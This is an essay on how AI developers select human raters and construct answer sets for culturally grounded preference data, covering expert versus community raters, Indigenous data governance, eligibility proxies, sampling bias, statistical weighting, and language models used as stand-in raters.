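OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of how well AI models understand Indian culture, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages and 10 subject areas, from food and sport to religion, law and ethics. OpenAI worked with partners to find 261 experts in India to write the questions, such as journalists, linguists, scholars and artists. They included an editor of a Kannada dictionary, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who specialises in the temples of Odisha. All were native-level speakers of the language they wrote in and also knew English.

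The experts wrote difficult questions about their own regions and specialities, each with an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of what a good answer should include or avoid. Each item on the list carries points according to its importance. Other experts reviewed the work until everyone approved it. OpenAI then tried the questions on its strongest models and kept only those that most models failed to answer acceptably. To score a new model, a grading program checks its answer against the list and divides the points earned by the points available.

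IndQA is a test, not preference data, but a developer could use the same method to judge answers for training. Training on those scores would build the experts' priorities into the model. In an invented example, the question is why a family avoids holding weddings in a certain month. The expert gives 5 points for explaining the custom's origin in a religious text, 3 for saying whether families still observe it, and 2 for noting that communities differ. An answer that covers only the origin scores 50%, and one that covers only current practice scores 30%. A bride's mother who knows the same facts might care more about current practice and give it 5 points and the origin 3, which would reverse the ranking.

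A grandmaster's priorities are probably the right ones for a question about chess, as are a professor's for one about temple architecture, but a specialist in an ethical question may also be a participant in the dispute. One of OpenAI's experts is a Tamil poet who campaigns for caste equity. The poet may know the arguments over caste better than most Tamils do, but a campaigner's ideal answer is likely to differ from a temple priest's, and peer review can't make either answer representative of Tamils in general. Requiring experts to know English also excludes most Indians, including many with deep knowledge of a craft or ritual.

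For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) chose raters for their experience of the culture rather than their professional distinction. They asked 108 people from 71 regions of India, all native speakers of the relevant languages, to mark mistakes in 540 stories that AI models had written about Indian life. The raters found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. In an earlier stage, one participant had objected that a story described *khakhra* as a freshly cooked breakfast, when it is a Gujarati snack that people usually buy or keep ready to eat.

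Anyone who grew up eating *khakhra* could have noticed this, but a specialist writing hard questions might never have thought to ask about it. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked mistakes into direct questions, the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. Models can evidently answer a question correctly and still get the same fact wrong in a story. A test of experts' questions would miss many such errors, while ordinary members of the culture can catch them by reading what the model writes.

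### Trained students and people from the neighbourhood

Specialist training can also fail to replace local experience. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) discusses a study by Desmond Patton and colleagues of images that gang-involved young people in Chicago had posted on Twitter. To detect posts that might lead to violence, the researchers had the images labelled by Chicago residents with ties to the community and by social work graduate students they had trained for the task. The two groups' labels differed significantly.

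The researchers called the community members the experts because they knew the local language and how gangs there operated. A student may read a photographed hand sign as a threat when a neighbour would recognise it as a tribute to a dead friend. But disagreement alone doesn't show which group was right, since neighbours might overlook a threat from someone they like. To find out, researchers would have to compare both groups' labels with what the young people said they had meant, or with what happened afterwards.

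Díaz and colleagues also cite research in which medical experts did worse than laypeople at judging whether a text stated a particular medical relationship. The experts more often said that it did when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was true. A scholar of religion could make the same mistake with a chatbot's answer, reading in a subtle meaning that an ordinary user would never see. Developers who want to know how users will understand an answer should therefore ask people like those users, even when a specialist knows more about the subject.

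People from different demographic groups can also share relevant experience. In another study that Díaz and colleagues review, models for detecting hate speech performed better when trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists. The activists had learned to recognise hate speech through their work, which is close to what standpoint theorists mean by achieving a standpoint.

### When a community has rules about who may speak

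Elders and community institutions often have knowledge that others lack, since they may have performed a ceremony for decades. But their distinctive claim is that they have the right to speak for the community, because many communities have rules about who may tell a story, explain a ritual or speak for a family.

Gattupalli, in *The Cultures That Calibrate AI*, argues that Indigenous knowledge is more like a governing document than a dataset, because it includes rules about who may interpret it and how the community must approve an interpretation. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about how a community governs its land. One is a tidy summary, and the other first explains who in that community has the authority to speak on the question. Gattupalli expects raters to mark the second answer down as incomplete or evasive. The essay gives no measurements to support this, but a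 developer could test it by showing both answers to raters inside and outside the community. If most of them preferred the summary, training on their ratings would teach the model to leave out who has the authority to speak.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network in New Zealand, published principles in 2018 for data about Māori people, language, culture and environments. Under these principles, individuals' rights over data must be balanced against those of the groups they belong to, and in some contexts the group's rights prevail. The principles also say that Māori decide which data are open to everyone and which are *tapu*, or restricted. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has applied similar ideas to AI. It gathered recordings of Māori speakers to build speech recognition tools, and kept control of the recordings as their guardian instead of handing them to a large technology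 company.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published comparable principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere, the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (2019). CARE here stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and is unrelated to the *CARE* dataset. The alliance wrote the principles partly in response to the open data movement, which focuses on whether other people can find and reuse data and pays less attention to who has the right to control it.

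If authority to control applied to preference data, a developer who wanted ratings of answers about burial grounds would first approach the body that the community recognises. They would agree on which subjects raters may judge, who keeps the records and what the developer may do with the trained model. Consent forms from ten individual members would not be enough, because the authority belongs to the community as a whole.

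Polling individuals can bypass a community's rules about who may decide, even when every rater is a sincere member. Suppose a developer asks 100 members whether a chatbot should retell a story from an initiation ceremony, and 60 say yes. But 90 of the 100 also believe that only the ceremony's keepers may decide this. The developer might report that the community approves by 60 to 40, without ever asking members whether their own answers should count. A poll on whether a defendant is guilty has the same defect, because most people who answer it would still want a jury to decide.

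### Whom the rules leave out

Such rules can protect the people who made them. At formal welcomes on a *marae*, a Māori community's meeting ground, many tribes reserve speechmaking for men, while women give the first call to the visitors. Some Māori defend these as complementary roles, and others consider the rule unfair. In 1998, the Māori activist Titewhai Harawira protested when Helen Clark, a white politician who then led New Zealand's opposition, was allowed to speak on a *marae* at Waitangi where Māori women could not. A developer who consulted only the authorised speakers on that *marae* might not have learned that anyone objected. Young people, people of low status and people who have left a religion can be left out for similar reasons. Julia Martinez's children, for example, had no vote on the membership rule that excluded them.

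Defenders of community authority can reply that outsiders have often used the plight of women or children as a reason to take decisions away from Indigenous peoples, and that communities change their own rules and a foreign company is a poor judge of when they should. This is a strong argument against a developer overruling a community about its own ceremonies. It is much weaker when the authority claims to report what all members believe, because a chief may have the right to speak first without knowing what younger women in the community think.

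A developer can respect the rules and still learn who disagrees with them. Elders' authority depends on members accepting it, so the developer can privately ask members who should decide a matter without asking them to decide it. In the initiation story example, 90 out of 100 people accept the keepers' authority. If the 10 who reject it were all among the group's 15 young women, the overall figure would hide that two-thirds of those women disagree. Even this survey may need the community's agreement, and some authorities will refuse. If they do, the developer should leave the restricted subject out and say so, instead of treating the refusal or the missing answers as consent.

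The keepers' authority also has limits. They have a good claim to decide whether a chatbot repeats a secret story, but a much weaker claim to decide what it tells a young woman from the community who asks whether she has to marry the man her uncles chose. She is asking about her own life, and her interests count even if every authorised speaker agrees with the uncles.

### Matching the question to the source

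Developers need to split many questions before they can choose whom to ask. "Does our religion require widows to remarry within the family?" combines a question about what a scripture or tradition says with one about what widows ought to do. A scholar can help with the first, but a much wider group that includes widows should answer the second. Governments are the best source only on what their own laws require.

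| Type of question | Example | Best-placed source | What the source offers | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | What does this proverb mean? | Specialists in the subject; ordinary members for everyday facts | Knowledge | Ask a second specialist from another region or school of thought |
| Etiquette | What should a guest bring to a house of mourning? | People of different ages who regularly attend such occasions | Knowledge of what others expect | Ask whether they would personally mind if a guest broke the rule |
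| Sacred matter | May a chatbot retell this ceremony's story? | The people or body whom the community's own rules authorise | Standing, and usually knowledge | Ask members privately whether they accept that authority |
| Contested moral issue | Should a widow decide for herself where to live? | A broad sample of members, including those whom the norm constrains | Knowledge of their own values, and standing as people affected | Report the disagreement, and who is on each side |

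## Choosing the raters

On a contested moral issue, a developer needs a broad sample of the people who live with it. The developer has to decide who is eligible and then make sure that participants resemble the community in age, schooling, region and so on. Recruiters apply the eligibility rule to strangers who fill in a form, so the rule has to rest on facts that people can report about themselves, such as where they have lived.

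### Eligibility rules and their mistakes

Recent projects have chosen raters by very different rules. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well language models spot cultural mistakes, used 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each had to have spent at least half of their life in the country and be proficient in both English and the local language. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two evaluators per country to check the customs that GPT-4o had described for five countries. All were native speakers of the relevant language with at least a high-school diploma and proficient English. Guo and colleagues described their core raters for *CARE* only as native speakers, while Liu, Samir and colleagues required raters to have lived in the country for five of the past fifteen years. A developer who cares most about what people learn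 at home could require, for example, ten years' residence and two parents from the country.

The table applies four of these rules to seven invented people, taking Nigeria as the country and Yoruba as the language.

| Person | Half of life in Nigeria | Five of the past fifteen years there | Ten years there and two Nigerian parents | Native speaker of Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba woman of 30 who left Lagos at 12 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
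| Yoruba man of 50 who left Lagos at 30 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Woman of 28, born in Lagos to Ghanaian parents, who has never lived elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Man of 35 with Nigerian parents who left at 2, grew up speaking English in London and returned at 25 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Igbo trader of 40 who has always lived in Lagos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| British manager of 50 who has spent six years in a gated compound in Lagos | No | Yes | No | No |
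| Yoruba farmer of 40 who has always lived across the border in Benin | No | No | No | Yes |

Which of these answers are mistakes depends on the community the developer has in mind. If the aim is to learn how people in Lagos live now, the five-in-fifteen rule does best, and its only clear error is the manager. If the aim is to learn what Yoruba people value wherever they live, the farmer becomes a good choice and the trader stops being one. Only the language rule gets both right.

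The half-of-life rule gives odd results as people age. The woman who left Lagos at 12 would have qualified until she was 24, then stopped qualifying even though she knew the culture as well as before. The man who left at 30 will still qualify at 59, after 29 years away. Requiring two local parents favours people who learned the culture at home, but it excludes the children of migrants and of mixed marriages, however long they have lived there. Julia Martinez's children would have failed such a rule because their father was Navajo.

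Native language is a poor guide to culture when many countries share it, since a native speaker of Arabic may come from Morocco or Oman. Choosing raters by native language also excludes minorities such as Kurdish speakers in Turkey. For Egypt, Tonga and colleagues treated Modern Standard Arabic as the native language, although Egyptians speak a different variety at home and learn the standard one mainly at school. A language requirement can therefore favor people with more schooling. Requiring English does this more directly, because it excludes most people in Indonesia and Bangladesh, especially those with little education. The raters for *JuICE* needed English because they judged answers in both languages, but a developer who collects ratings only in Bengali could drop the requirement.

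For Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues considered nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and self-reported identity together. They accepted people for whom these facts consistently indicated a lasting connection with the culture. This would exclude the manager, but it also makes it harder for people whose facts conflict, such as returnees and children of migrants, to qualify. As a result, the pool of raters can be more uniform than the community.

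Participants in Singapore had to name the one culture they identified with most, and the form listed Singaporean, Chinese and Indian culture as separate options. The researchers recruited across Singapore's ethnic groups but required everyone to report an affiliation with Singaporean culture, so they may have turned away a Tamil Singaporean who chose "Indian". They also required some familiarity with language models, which probably excludes more old and poor people than young and rich ones. The form recorded participants' level of education but not the country where they studied, so researchers can't use it to compare insiders educated abroad with those educated at home.

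A developer can avoid many of these problems by accepting a broad range of raters, recording where they have lived and gone to school, and applying each eligibility rule afterwards to see whether the results change. This puts the raters' privacy at risk, because such a history can identify someone even without a name.

### Birth, residence and nationality as proxies

Developers who work with existing data rarely have such a history. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets of safety ratings that recorded both the raters' demographics and at least one fact about their country. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified. None of the eight recorded which culture the raters identified with, so the researchers had to use proxies.

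As a proxy for culture, they preferred country of birth or of longest residence to current country of residence, because a recent immigrant may not have had time to adapt. They also preferred country of birth to nationality, because people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a rating platform.

To test these preferences, they used each proxy to place raters in a cultural zone of the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as the Latin American or the Confucian zone. They then checked how much the zone helped a statistical model predict the raters' scores. The measure was the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

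AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the likelihood, which is how probable people's ratings are under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. A closer fit to the ratings lowers it and each extra quantity raises it by 2, so a proxy has to improve the fit enough to make up for the quantities it adds. The model without a culture term already allowed for some raters being harsher and some items being worse than others.

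| Dataset | Proxy used to assign a cultural zone | AIC | Change from no culture term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | None | 59,505.8 | |
| PRISM | Country of birth | 59,498.5 | −7.3 |
| PRISM | Country of residence | 59,501.6 | −4.2 |
| PRISM | Birth and residence combined | 59,517.4 | +11.6 |
| DIVE (AI-generated images) | None | 84,658.1 | |
| DIVE | Country of birth | 84,650.6 | −7.5 |
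| DIVE | Nationality | 84,665.1 | +7.0 |
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | None | 5,273.4 | |
| NLPositionality | Country of longest residence | 5,277.7 | +4.3 |
| NLPositionality | Country of residence | 5,278.5 | +5.1 |

In PRISM, a model that sorts raters by birthplace is about 4.7 times as well supported as one that sorts them by residence. Sorting by birthplace improves the fit by about 21 points, minus a 14-point penalty for the seven quantities it adds. Sorting by residence improves the fit by about 16 points, minus a 12-point penalty. The birthplace model therefore comes out 3.1 points ahead, which gives a ratio of e^(3.1/2) ≈ 4.7.

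That evidence is modest, and it depends on the raters who had moved between zones, because the two proxies match for everyone else. PRISM's participants also rated their own conversations, so scores may differ between zones partly because people talked about different things.

DIVE is a special case because all its raters lived in Britain or the United States, although they were born in about 50 countries. Birthplace therefore distinguished groups of immigrants from one another and from local people. It no longer improved predictions once Saakyan and colleagues controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, so it may have been a proxy for ethnicity. Cultural zone still improved predictions after that adjustment in six of the eight datasets, including PRISM.

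Saakyan and colleagues take the NLPositionality result to confirm that where a rater has lived longest is a better proxy for culture than where they live now. But the two proxies scored less than a point apart, and both did worse than leaving culture out. About 97% of that dataset's raters belonged to a single zone, so it could hardly have shown an effect of culture.

Even the useful proxies explain little about individual raters. Birthplace accounted for 1.4% of the variation between raters in PRISM, and cultural zone accounted for about 5% on average across the eight datasets. Two raters from the same zone can easily disagree more than two from different zones.

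Even if birthplace predicted people's ratings much better, that wouldn't show that people born in a country are authorities on its values. If people from one country tended to avoid the ends of any rating scale, their birthplace would help predict their scores for everything, including pictures of kitchen appliances, but that wouldn't mean they knew more about their country. Conversely, an expert on a country's funerals might judge violent images just as everyone else does, so her background wouldn't help predict her ratings of them.

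Having raters guess the results of a national survey would test more directly whether they can speak for their culture. Saakyan and colleagues studied a different question, whether safety ratings vary with culture. They recommend using place of birth or longest residence to identify a rater's culture only when developers have neither the raters' own account of their culture nor a survey of their values.

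### Differences within a culture

Eligible raters can still differ greatly. Yao and colleagues measured these differences with one of their values questionnaires, a set of 21 short descriptions of people. They scored each participant's answers from 0 to 5 and used them to calculate scores on ten values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and self-direction. They subtracted each participant's own average so that the scores would reflect priorities and not a general tendency to agree. They then averaged the scores within each group and measured the distance between two groups as the average gap across the ten values.

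The distance was 0.354 points between cultures and 0.306 points between demographic groups within the same culture. By these figures, older Koreans would represent younger Koreans almost as poorly as Japanese people would represent Koreans.

The comparison probably exaggerates the differences within cultures, because small groups differ more by chance. If people's scores on each value have a standard deviation of 0.8, two groups of 30 with identical values will appear about 0.16 points apart, and two samples of 200 only about 0.06. The four cultures were also all Asian, and three share Confucian influences, so comparing Japan with Nigeria might have shown a much larger difference between cultures. But chance can't easily explain all the differences within cultures, because random subsets of a country's participants, some containing only a fifth of them, generally matched the full sample better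 than single demographic groups did.

Developers therefore need to recruit eligible raters from across the groups whose values might differ. The groups that matter vary by country. Yao and colleagues balanced age and gender everywhere, but they also considered region in China, ethnicity in Singapore, and whether people lived in a major metropolitan area in Japan and South Korea.

Filling every combination of these categories is impractical. Six adult age brackets, two genders and five Chinese regions make 60 combinations, and the Chinese sample had only 210 people. The researchers recruited in batches and gave priority to candidates from groups that were still short. They aimed to include enough people from each group, not to match the population's exact proportions. This allows comparisons between groups, but a plain average of everyone's answers may misrepresent the country as a whole.

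### Whom recruiters can reach

A project can include a representative sample without using it for training. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, recruited by the polling company YouGov to match each country's population in age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also in race. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts.

Zhang and colleagues collected the comparisons they released for training, called Community Alignment, from a separate pool of 3,603 people. They hired these people through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. From this pool they assembled subsets, 2,215 people in all, that were balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They avoid calling the subsets representative because, unlike the survey sample, the subsets did not match the population on education or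 region.

The distinction matters because a pool can have the right proportion of women and of every age group and still consist almost entirely of city graduates. Citing the survey as evidence that the training data represent India would confuse the two samples. Indian participants answered in Hindi or English, so the survey also leaves out people who read neither. It could still help a developer check how unusual its hired raters are, by having both groups judge the same prompts and comparing their answers.

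Online platforms may not have enough of the people a developer needs. Yao and colleagues found that Prolific had only dozens of potential raters in China and Singapore and hundreds in Japan and South Korea, so they recruited through local companies. This cost, including the companies' services, about $15 an hour per participant in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. At those rates, three hours' work from each of 200 people would cost about $9,000 in China and $17,100 in Japan.

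The raters for *JuICE* were recruited mainly through universities and Prolific, and they were far from typical of their countries. Thirteen of the 14 Bangladeshis were men, and ten were 24 or younger. Nine of the ten South Koreans were women, and eight were 24 or younger. No rater outside the United States was over 44. Fourteen people are too few to describe Bangladesh's online raters in general, but they show how lopsided a convenience sample can be. This may matter little when raters are checking whether a story has put its character in a coffee shop where Bangladeshis would expect a roadside tea stall, but it matters far more when they are judging what a wife owes her husband's parents.

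Even a perfect random sample of internet users would miss everyone who is offline. If c is the share of the community that recruiters can reach, R the share of reachable people who prefer answer A, and U the share of unreachable people who do, then

expected panel result − true figure = (1 − c) × (R − U).

Táíwò's figure of 44% of the world's population without internet access leaves 56% online. If 60% of people online and 40% of people offline prefer answer A, a panel recruited online will report about 60% when the true figure is about 51%. In a poorer country where only 30% are online, the same difference of opinion would make the panel wrong by 14 points. Recruiting more people online does not reduce this error. The World Values Survey mostly avoids it by interviewing people face to face, and a developer could pay local interviewers to read pairs of answers aloud to people who are offline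 or can't read.

### What weighting can correct

Developers who know how their raters differ from the population can give some raters' answers more weight. Suppose 200 raters compare two answers to a widow who asks whether she may live alone. Answer A tells her the choice is hers, and answer B advises her to follow her husband's family. Answer A is chosen by 70% of the 160 raters who were educated abroad and 40% of the 40 who were educated in their own country. Altogether, 128 of the 200 raters, or 64%, prefer A.

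If only 5% of the population was educated abroad, raters from that group should determine 5% of the result instead of 80%:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 40% = 41.5%.

The majority now favours B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score minus B's falls from 0.58 to −0.34, so a model trained on the weighted data would learn to score B higher.

The developer doesn't need to know exactly what share of the population was educated abroad. The estimate would be 40.6% if the share were 2%, and 44.5% if it were 15%. The larger problem is that the estimate now depends mostly on the few home-educated raters. Each of them has a weight of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, while each rater educated abroad has a weight of 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625, so one home-educated rater counts as much as 76 raters educated abroad.

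The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision. If w is each rater's weight, then

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 200² / (160 × 0.0625² + 40 × 4.75²) ≈ 44.

With 44 raters, the 95% interval is

41.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.415 × 0.585 / 44),

or about 27% to 56%. The developer cannot tell which answer most people prefer. The unweighted figure of 64% has a much narrower interval, from about 57% to 71%, but that interval does not even contain the weighted estimate. Publishing only the raw result would make it look precise and conceal that it describes the wrong population.

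Recruiting mostly home-educated raters from the start requires far fewer people. With 190 home-educated raters and 10 educated abroad, the interval would run from about 35% to 48%, which is enough to conclude that most people prefer B. With the original mix, the developer would need about 900 raters to reach the same precision, and the more than 700 educated abroad would add almost nothing to it.

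Weighting cannot replace people who are missing altogether. The 40 home-educated raters all had internet access and probably more schooling than most. Suppose that such people make up only 30% of the home-educated population, and that just 25% of the remaining 70% would choose A. The true figure for the whole population is then

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × (0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 25%) ≈ 31.5%.

The weighted estimate is ten points too high. Hiring more home-educated raters online would only narrow the interval around 41.5%, because the developer would still have no answers from the missing people to weight.

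Nor can a large number of judgments make up for a small number of people. Half of the raters in Community Alignment made at least 67 comparisons, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If n raters make m judgments each, the effective number of judgments on a general tendency, such as a preference for traditional answers, is roughly

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With ρ = 0.1, 100 raters who make 100 judgments each provide about as much information as 920 independent judgments. If 1,000 raters make 10 judgments each, the same total of 10,000 is worth about 5,300. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually hire more people and ask less of each, unless finding and training each new rater is very expensive.

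### Language models as stand-ins

If the right raters are expensive to reach, a developer may want to have a language model imitate them. Yao and colleagues tested this with nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, and five developed for Japanese, Korean or South-East Asian users. They also trained 22 versions of another model on existing cultural data, including *CARE*. The models answered the same questionnaires and situational questions as the human participants. They answered with no assigned identity, as typical members of a culture, or as individuals with a given age, gender and background.

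Assigning the models an identity brought their questionnaire answers closer to people's overall, but it did not consistently help with the situational questions. Random subsets of real participants still matched their community much better than the models did. The models' imitations also varied too little between demographic groups. Some of this difference from people may come from the method, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers less random when they gave models individual profiles, while small human groups differ partly by chance.

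The models also matched some groups better than others. Their answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to older people's. In Singapore, they were closer to the answers of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. A developer who wanted personal values would therefore get something closer to perceived norms. On a subject like women's work in Saudi Arabia, the model might reproduce what men wrongly believe other men think, rather than what those men actually think.

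Saakyan and colleagues gave models the narrower task of predicting whether most raters from each quarter of the Inglehart-Welzel map would call an item unsafe. The 7,119 items came from three safety datasets. They trained two models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The minimum baseline was a rule that calls everything unsafe. The models beat this rule on two datasets but not consistently on the third, the only one with ratings from all four quarters. On that dataset, they did no better than the rule in two quarters, secular countries that emphasise survival and traditional countries that emphasise self-expression. All four models were small, so stronger ones may do better, although Yao and colleagues found a clear gap with much larger models.

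Models also miss mistakes that local readers notice. In one story that the raters for *JuICE* checked, the scent of jasmine in Indonesia signified peace, but Indonesians often associate it with funerals and spirits. *JuICE* tested how well ten models could find errors in such stories and in advice. The best model had an F1 score of 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found. No model found more than 48% of the errors that human raters had identified.

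Imitating a group's preferences more accurately would solve only part of the problem, because a developer could predict what Yoruba widows prefer without having consulted any of them.

A more promising use for models is to decide which items most need a varied group of human raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to pick out items that raters from only one quarter of the map considered unsafe. Half of the items were of this type, and raters from every quarter considered the other half safe, so a model that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.67. The better model reached 0.72, a small improvement.

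Even this could save money. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items divide raters in this way, and that a model correctly classifies 72% of both types. It will flag 72 of the divisive items and 252 of the others. Paying a varied group to rate only those 324 items would cost about a third as much as having them rate everything. The model would miss the other 28 divisive items, so the group should also rate a random sample of the unflagged items. To train the model, the developer would first need ratings from people in each part of the map. The developer could spend some of the savings on raters who are harder to reach.

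## Writing the questions and the answers that raters compare

A developer can recruit the right raters and still keep them from expressing their values if none of the answers they compare reflects those values. Suppose a widow in Ibadan would tell any grieving person to pray with family, but both answers she is shown recommend a therapist. She picks the warmer one, and the developer records only a preference about tone.

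### When every answer has the same values

Developers usually produce the answers by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this produces a variety of values. For most of the prompts in their five-country survey, participants chose among four answers: one from each end of an Inglehart-Welzel scale, a balanced answer, and a model's ordinary answer. The researchers scored participants on each scale by averaging the positions of the answers they picked. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on.

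In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with economic and physical security, than any model's typical answers.

The 41% is a rough figure because each person's score rests on very few choices. Participants picked the ordinary model answer 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, and the main analysis leaves these choices out because that answer usually duplicated one end of the scale. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, so an American's score on one scale would average only about three answers. Someone who picked three answers at random would typically score about 0.24 away from the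 middle of a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent variety among people is due to chance.

The sets of answers give clearer evidence, because raters can choose only from what is in front of them. When models wrote four answers separately, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, and one with survival values 30% of the time. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being traditional, the chance that a set of n answers includes at least one is

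1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including a traditional one, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. A developer would then have to show raters 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

Zhang and colleagues instead ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of answer in a set makes another of the same type less likely. The method raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. In one example, a user says they are procrastinating and want to chat. When GPT-4o wrote four answers separately, all of them began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one warned that chatting might be another way to delay, and another said that life isn't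 all about productivity.

The researchers tested whether the wider choice matters for training, using PRISM's opening prompts. They prepared three versions of the answers: four that one Llama model wrote separately, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four that the Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o then played a rater who always chose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether each trained model's answers expressed the value more than the original model's did. The table gives the results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

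| Value the simulated rater preferred | One model, answers written separately | 21 models | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Changing the instruction given to a single model helped much more than using 21 models instead of one. But when the researchers gave the small model ten past choices as examples instead of training it, none of the three versions moved it towards survival values.

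GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a very consistent rater. It doesn't show that real people would be happier with the trained models. The method also depends on how the model represents diverse values. A model may write a traditional answer that no traditional person would give, and raters may reject it because it sounds false. In an early pilot, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe their own answer if none of the options met their expectations. A developer can keep this feature in the main collection and ask members of the community to correct the answers before raters see them.

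### Why raters choose an answer

Even when the answers differ in values, raters may choose between them for other reasons. PRISM participants commented on the replies they had rated, and Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons given in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects. A comment could give several reasons. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of the comments, factual accuracy in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4%, and agreement with the participant's values in only 11.4%.

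The 11.4% probably understates how much values matter. A man who likes an answer because it tells him to consult his father may write only that it was helpful. PRISM's answers also came from ordinary sampling, so many probably differed little in values. But when Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of answers into four groups by how far apart their values were, mentions of values did not rise steadily with the distance. They were 5.7% in the closest group, 15.5% and 13.9% in the next two, and 10.4% in the group with the largest differences.

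Mixing the reasons together can reverse a result. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores can be split into two parts,

s_A − s_B = v + q,

where v is the part due to values and q the part due to quality. Suppose 64% of a community would choose a faith answer over an equally well-written secular one, so that v is 0.58. If the model writes secular answers more fluently and this is worth 0.9 points, the gap becomes −0.32, and only 42% choose the faith answer. The developer would wrongly conclude that most of the community prefers secular advice. Editing both answers to the same standard would prevent this.

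People can also give the same answer for different reasons. In Re³Culture, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wrote that media companies should be accountable for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about sharing only accurate, verified information, while the one from China put public safety and social order first. They might well disagree about whether to publish a true report that could cause panic.

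### Ranking the values behind an answer

This is why Yao and colleagues had Re³Culture's participants rank the values behind each answer. Participants chose from a short list of plainly worded values, such as "being honest while staying tactful", and could add their own. The researchers had compiled the lists from the answers of language models, many of them imitating people from different cultures. A value missing from the models' answers would therefore appear only if a participant added it.

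To check that the order of the values carried information, the researchers had a language model judge whether each answer fitted its ranking, then swapped the top two values and had the model judge again. With the original rankings, 95.3% of answers were consistent with the chosen values, and 34.9% clearly reflected their order. After the swap, the figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%. The order therefore carries some information, but in about 60% of cases the judge could not tell from the answer which value came first.

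Part of this consistency comes from the procedure. Participants wrote each answer to fit a ranking they had just made, and reviewers sent back answers in which a lower-ranked value dominated. The judge is a language model and may also share the blind spots of the models that supplied the lists. The test does not show that a model trained on rankings would give people better advice.

Ranking is also slow. Participants had to complete 12 questions or work for three hours. At the rates Yao and colleagues paid, a question that takes 15 minutes costs about $7 in Japan. A developer could collect ordinary comparisons from everyone and rankings from a smaller random group. Zhang and colleagues took an intermediate approach and have written explanations for 44% of their comparisons.

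### General values and concrete cases

A values questionnaire costs much less than rankings for dozens of situations, and some researchers, such as Agarwal and colleagues, use survey answers to predict what people would want a chatbot to say. Yao and colleagues tested how well general values predict priorities in concrete cases by comparing participants' questionnaire answers with their rankings in those cases. When participants ranked one value above another in a case, their questionnaire answers gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

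This was a hard test because it covered only values the participant already considered relevant to the case. GPT-5.4 also sorted the listed values into the questionnaire's ten broad categories, which added error. A questionnaire may still describe broad differences between populations, but it is a weak predictor of what a person would put first in a particular situation.

One reason is that priorities change with the subject. On law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20% of the total weight in participants' rankings and self-direction 15%. On personal life choices, conformity received 12% and self-direction 36%. Someone may want people to obey the law and still think a daughter should choose her own career, and no single ranking of values describes both views.

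### Who picks the situations

The choice of situations can also hide differences between cultures. On Zhang and colleagues' everyday prompts, people's positions on the two scales looked similar in all five countries. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were not political. They included requests for productivity tips and for an explanation of who the Normans were. When the team later had a model write prompts for the training data, they told it to avoid subjects including politics, human rights and mental health, though raters could also raise their own.

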